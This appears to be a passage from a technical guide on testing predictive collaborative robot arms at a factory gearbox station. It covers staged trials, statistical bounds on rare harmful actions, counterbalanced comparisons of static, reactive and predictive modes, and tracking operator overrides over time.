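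Two more recent projects have reached real production lines, but neither is about predicting what operators will do. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot that helps inspect kitchen appliances in a Turkish factory, and *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots with learned controllers on a live electric-motor line. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* is closer to the topic, because it describes software that uses recordings of where people spend their time. Productivity rose by 9% in a cell whose protective field had shrunk by about 17%, but this was over a test period, and the new field didn't depend on live predictions. *Visual Proactivity* (2026), a study of robots that hand over objects, leaves long-term effects on trust and efficiency to future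 work.

Schlund and Kostolani (2022), in *Towards Designing Adaptive and Personalized Work Systems in Manufacturing*, report that developers of context-aware work systems lack standards and guidelines, so they build each system ad hoc and struggle to turn prototypes into working applications. The following order of tests is a sensible default, not an established procedure.

### Six tests, from recordings to daily use

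Nobody is near a moving arm during the first two tests, and the later tests gradually expose operators to the system's mistakes. The criteria in the table are examples for the gearbox station, where the arm brings either the shaft tray or the bearing tray. A team should write down its own criteria before it sees any results.

| Test | What it can show | Pass criterion | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
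| Recorded data from operators absent from training | Whether the predictor works on new people, early enough for the arm | Half a second ahead, it beats a program that guesses the usual next part, for every operator tested | It does no better than that program for some operators, such as left-handed ones |
| Simulation with deliberate wrong predictions | What the controller does when the predictor fails | Every planted error wastes only time | A planted error takes the arm past a safety limit or traps a part or a hand |
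| Hidden person in place of the predictor | Whether good predictions would help at this station | Operators finish sooner, or with less effort, than with a call button | Near-perfect predictions bring no gain |
| Shadow operation | Accuracy and calibration in live work | For four weeks, predictions above the threshold come true often enough to justify acting | Wrong fetches would have exceeded the agreed number per shift in any week |
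| Supervised pilot | How the operators and the machine affect each other | Predictive control beats reactive control by a margin set beforehand, and no other measure is clearly worse | The arm causes harm, or an operator wants to end the trial |
| Monitored use | Whether the results last | Every measure stays within limits set from the pilot | A measure leaves its limits, and the arm goes back to fetching on command |

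Testing a model repeatedly on the same recordings can give misleading results, because each time the engineers adjust the model after seeing a result, they fit it a little more closely to the operators in the test set. They should therefore set aside a few operators' recordings and use them only once, to test the final version.

In the simulation, the team replaces the predictor's output with errors it has chosen:

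- the wrong part, with a stated probability of 0.99;
- the right part, but two seconds early, while the operator's hands are where the tray will go;
- an answer that switches between shaft and bearing several times a second;
- a frozen value, or none at all.

The team then repeats these errors on the real arm with nobody within reach, because a simulated arm may brake better than the real one. Neither test can show what a surprised operator would do.

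The third test is a Wizard-of-Oz experiment. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built towers of coloured toy bricks from memory. They built one tower alone, one with a mobile robot that fetched bricks on request and one with the robot fetching bricks unasked. A person at a desk three metres away secretly steered the robot, but participants believed this person was only monitoring the session.

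Two thirds of the participants preferred the robot that acted without being asked. But participants were fastest working alone, and their times with the two kinds of robot help did not differ significantly. Arreghini and colleagues suggest that people lost time waiting for the robot to move. A factory that gets this result should look for a faster way to deliver parts before it pays for a predictor. If the hidden person does help, the team can repeat the test with deliberate mistakes at the rate found in the recorded data, to see how much of the benefit remains.

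Shadow operation exposes the system to conditions missing from laboratory tests, such as rework, product changes and different shifts. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* lists varying light, poor synchronisation between sensors and incompatible drivers among the deployment problems that research neglects. Shadow operation can also make the predictor look more accurate than it will be in use. If the operator still presses a button to call for each tray, the software may learn to use her hand's movement towards the button as a cue. That cue will disappear once the arm fetches trays without being asked. The team should hide the button from the predictor and ignore any prediction made after the operator has pressed it.

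In the supervised pilot, an engineer stands by to stop the arm if necessary. Being watched may make operators more or less willing to override the system, so the last weeks of the pilot should run without an observer at the station.

### How much a trial can prove

Suppose that in shadow operation the software gave 200 predictions a probability of 90%, and 164 of them (82%) came true. Under the costs used earlier for the gearbox station, the arm should act above 85% and ask below it, so it would act on these predictions when it should ask.

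Based on the software's probabilities, acting would save 26 minutes over a shift with 600 such fetches. At the observed rate, acting would save about 15 minutes and asking would save about 18. The team can correct the overestimate by having the controller treat a stated 90% as 82%, then check the correction on new data.

Even if the 200 predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 87%, so the true rate could be slightly above the threshold. Narrowing the interval to within three percentage points of the estimate would take about 630 predictions.

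Harmful actions, meaning those that damage a part or do something worse, are harder to measure because they should be rare. Suppose the arm completes 300 trial fetches without one. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate is about 1%. When no harmful action occurs, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

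With 600 actions in a shift, a bound of 1% allows six harmful actions per shift. To lower the bound to one harmful action per shift, the team would need about 1,800 trials without harm, and to lower it to one in 240 shifts, about 430,000. A pilot can therefore support a claim about scratched housings, but it can't replace the safety functions as protection against injury.

The bound of 1% also assumes that the trials are independent. If ten operators each did 30 of them, the trials probably aren't, because one operator's habits affect all of hers. The intraclass correlation expresses how much more alike one operator's trials are than trials by different operators, with 0 meaning no more alike. To allow for it, statisticians divide the number of trials by

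1 + (trials per operator − 1) × intraclass correlation

With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the bound is about 4%.

| Trials without harm | Worth in independent trials | Upper 95% bound | Harmful actions this allows per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, treated as independent | 300 | 1.0% | 6 |
| 300 from 10 operators | 77 | 3.8% | 23 |
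| 3,000 from 10 operators | 97 | 3.0% | 18 |
| 300 from 30 operators | 158 | 1.9% | 11 |

Running ten times as many trials with the same ten people barely improves the bound, while spreading the original 300 trials over 30 people halves it. A team that can recruit more operators should do so before extending the trial.

These figures are approximate because the formula was developed for estimating averages, and here it is applied to events that never happened. A run without any harmful actions also gives no information about how such actions cluster, so the team has to use the correlation for a more common error, such as ordinary wrong fetches. The correction is too severe if the ten operators are the only people who will ever use the station, because the trial then includes every user.

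### Isolating the value of prediction

A trial that compares a predictive arm with the old station can show that the new station is better, but not that prediction is the reason, because the new arm may also be faster, more responsive or more adjustable. To test the effect of prediction itself, the team has to run the same station in four versions.

| Version | When the arm brings a tray | What the comparison isolates |
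|---|---|---|
| Static | After a fixed interval, in a fixed order | The baseline |
| Operator-adjusted | When the operator calls for one | Against static: the value of her control |
| Reactive | Once her hand has arrived at a bin | Against static: the value of automatic adaptation |
| Predictive | When the predicted probability passes the threshold | Against reactive: the value of prediction |

The comparison between the predictive and operator-adjusted versions matters most for the purchase, because a call button is the cheap alternative. A few cycles without the robot are also worth adding, because the robots in the brick experiment would have looked better if nobody had built a tower alone.

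Few experiments directly compare machines that predict what people will do with machines that only react. *Proactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Cooperation* (Basei, Lamon and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which ten people assembled blocks while a robot arm moved objects in the same area. One version of the software planned the arm's path around the person's current position, while the other also used a forecast of the person's movements over the next second.

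| Average in a five-minute task | Reactive | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 12.7 | 15.5 |
| Stops followed by a new plan, per task | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Changes of plan while moving, per task | 0.49 | 2.66 |

In a test by Basei and colleagues, prediction raised the number of completed tasks by 22%. They used a general forecasting model without adjusting it to their own data, which is encouraging for a small factory. But they call the evaluation preliminary, and they advised participants to keep their movements in front of the robot to a minimum, which an operator with a quota may not do. The arm also changed its plan while moving more than five times as often with prediction as without it. The evaluation did not measure how people experienced this, so it is unclear whether they found the predictive arm smoother or harder to follow.

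The order of the four versions matters because people get faster with practice. If everyone used the predictive arm last, practice would count in its favour. With static (S), operator-adjusted (O), reactive (R) and predictive (P), four orders solve the problem:

- S, O, P, R
- O, R, S, P
- R, P, O, S
- P, S, R, O

Across the four orders, each version comes once in every position and directly follows every other version once. The team assigns an equal number of operators to each order and lets everyone practise with all the versions first.

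Each version should also be tested on the same mix of tasks. Arreghini and colleagues balanced the order but gave each kind of help its own colour pattern. If one pattern was easier to remember, the help paired with it would have looked better than it was. At the gearbox station, each version should be tested with the same mixture of tight and loose shafts.

Experimenters most easily overlook the need to match the arm's average speed across the modes they compare. The small gearbox trial in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* did not match it, and neither did a larger recent experiment, *Dynamic velocity scaling for industrial collaborative robots* (Manzardo, Fraboni and colleagues, 2026). In the larger experiment, 26 people assembled wooden boxes with a robot arm in three modes, in random order. In one mode, the arm kept to its normal speed. In another, it sped up when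 the person looked towards it, to as much as twice that speed. In the third, software also adjusted the size of the increase according to the person's pupils, with a limit of three times the normal speed.

The average time per box fell from 143 seconds in the first mode to 121 in the second and 117 in the third. However, the adaptive arm never ran slower than the static one. If people spent 65 seconds per box waiting for the arm to move, running it 50% faster would save about 22 seconds, which is the whole difference between the first two modes.

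Manzardo and colleagues reply that the static arm was already running at the highest speed ISO/TS 15066 allowed. But the adaptive arm was allowed to exceed that speed. They also argue that a slow baseline couldn't explain the further gain in the third mode. But it could, because the speed limit rose from two to three times normal. The experiment shows that a faster arm with gaze control shortened the work without significantly changing the number of errors, but not how much the gaze control contributed.

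The simplest remedy is to measure the predictive arm's average speed in a first round and run the static arm at that speed. A stricter one is a yoked control, in which one person receives the same changes that the system made for someone else. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a trial in game-based learning, explains that any difference between the two people can then come from the adaptation but not from the amount of help. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) included a yoked group in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, which tested brain signals as a trigger for automation.

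In a yoked comparison at the gearbox station, the arm would replay the speeds and fetches from one operator's session while another operator worked, with all safety functions active. The replayed help may suit the second operator by coincidence, a risk noted in the learning trial. This is likely in repetitive work, where operators need the same tray at about the same time, so the comparison may understate the value of adaptation.

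The same method can separate the benefit of choosing an adjustable machine's settings from the benefit of the settings themselves. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* explains this reasoning as it applies to people who choose their own practice tasks. If operators who set the arm's speed do better than those who receive someone else's settings, having the choice helped them. If both groups do equally well, and better than operators using the static arm, the settings themselves were better, and the factory could simply adopt them.

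The team also has to decide how many operators to test. Suppose a three-second saving per gearbox would justify the predictor, and the saving varies between operators with a standard deviation of six seconds. A trial then needs about 34 operators for an 80% chance of detecting the saving, or 36 to put equal numbers in each of the four orders. Most stations have fewer. Longer sessions make each operator's average more precise, but they don't show how other operators would respond.

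### Measures beyond cycle time

Cycle time should include everything that delays the work. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* distinguishes the robot's nominal cycle time from its effective time on the line, which includes pauses for safety and material handling. For the gearbox station, the best single figure is working time divided by the number of good gearboxes, because stoppages and rework both raise it.

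Output alone would miss most of the ways in which operators lose control, so a trial needs at least six other measures.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Wrong actions per shift | Count trays that the operator sends back or doesn't use, and check a sample of fetches on video |
| Overrides | Log each one with its type, and compare the total with the number of wrong actions |
| Time to notice a wrong action | Plant a few harmless wrong fetches at random, and time her first response from the moment the arm moves |
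| Recovery after the predictor fails | Switch the predictor off at a safe moment, and time how long she takes to return to a steady pace with the call button |
| Workload | Give the same short questionnaire after each version |
| Manual skill | Repeat the timed run without the arm after four, eight and twelve weeks |

The team should tell operators beforehand that it will introduce wrong fetches on purpose, but not when. Otherwise, operators may lose trust in a system that was working correctly, or blame themselves.

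A count of mistakes makes it easier than a percentage does to judge whether an arm's error rate is tolerable. An arm that fetches correctly 82% of the time makes 108 mistakes in an eight-hour shift of 600 fetches, or roughly one every four minutes.

The team should record errors rather than rely on people's memory of them. In the brick experiment, participants estimated that they had made 12 errors in total when working alone and 6 with the robot that helped on request. The actual totals were 6 and 10, so a team relying on a questionnaire would have ranked the two conditions in the wrong order.

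A measure is also of little use if the adaptation changes it directly. Manzardo and colleagues used how widely people's gaze wandered to assess both their workload and how reliable the robot seemed to them. But the robot's arm sped up when people looked at it, and several participants said they could partly control it this way. Someone who watches the arm to keep it moving will look around less, whether or not the work has become easier. For a gaze-controlled machine, workload needs a measure that doesn't involve the eyes.

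### When to test again

Passing all six tests shows only that the system works for the model, product and group of operators tested. Bernabei and Costantino want adaptive systems to be evaluated periodically, but they note that no methods yet exist for telling whether a system adapts at the right time and in the right direction. Certain events should therefore trigger retests in addition to the scheduled ones.

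- After a model update, the new version goes through the recorded data and the planted errors, then runs in shadow beside the old one before it controls the arm. The team keeps the old version so that it can go back.
- A new product changes the order of work and may add movements that the model has never seen. The arm fetches on command until shadow operation has covered the new product.
- With new operators, the arm asks instead of acting during their first shifts, while the team checks the predictor's calibration on their work.
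- After someone moves or replaces a sensor, the team measures delays and position errors again and repeats the tests with frozen and missing data. If the sensor belongs to a safety function, that function needs its own verification.
- When overrides drift outside their usual range, the team checks a sample of fetches on video before it changes anything.

For the last trigger, the team needs both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose operators averaged 30 overrides per shift in the pilot. If overrides occurred independently, about 14 to 46 per shift would be normal variation. Real overrides tend to come in bursts, for example during a bad batch of parts, so the variation between shifts in the pilot is a better guide for setting the limits.

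The factory should also agree in advance who may act on an alarm. According to *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, users in beta tests were reluctant to change a protective field that had already passed acceptance. Managers may be equally reluctant to switch off a predictor that everyone is used to.

A fall in overrides needs as much attention as a rise, because it can mean either that the machine predicts better or that operators have given up correcting it. The number of overrides can be the same in both cases, so the team has to divide it by the number of wrong actions the machine took.

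| Per shift | At the start | Better predictions | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fetches | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Overrides of wrong fetches | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| Share overridden | 80% | 80% | 27% |

The team must use video or planted errors to count wrong fetches, because a log that counts every accepted tray as correct would include wrong trays that operators accepted because they had given up correcting the machine. Even video can miss how the operators and the machine have adapted to each other, so the team also needs to run a few shifts with the predictor switched off.

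If operators are sending back a smaller share of the wrong trays, they can usually explain why. They may have stopped noticing wrong trays, found that sending one back takes longer than working around it, or learned that supervisors read the log. The team can test whether sending trays back takes too long by moving the override key closer to the operator's hand. If overrides rise while the number of wrong fetches stays the same, the old key was too inconvenient to use.
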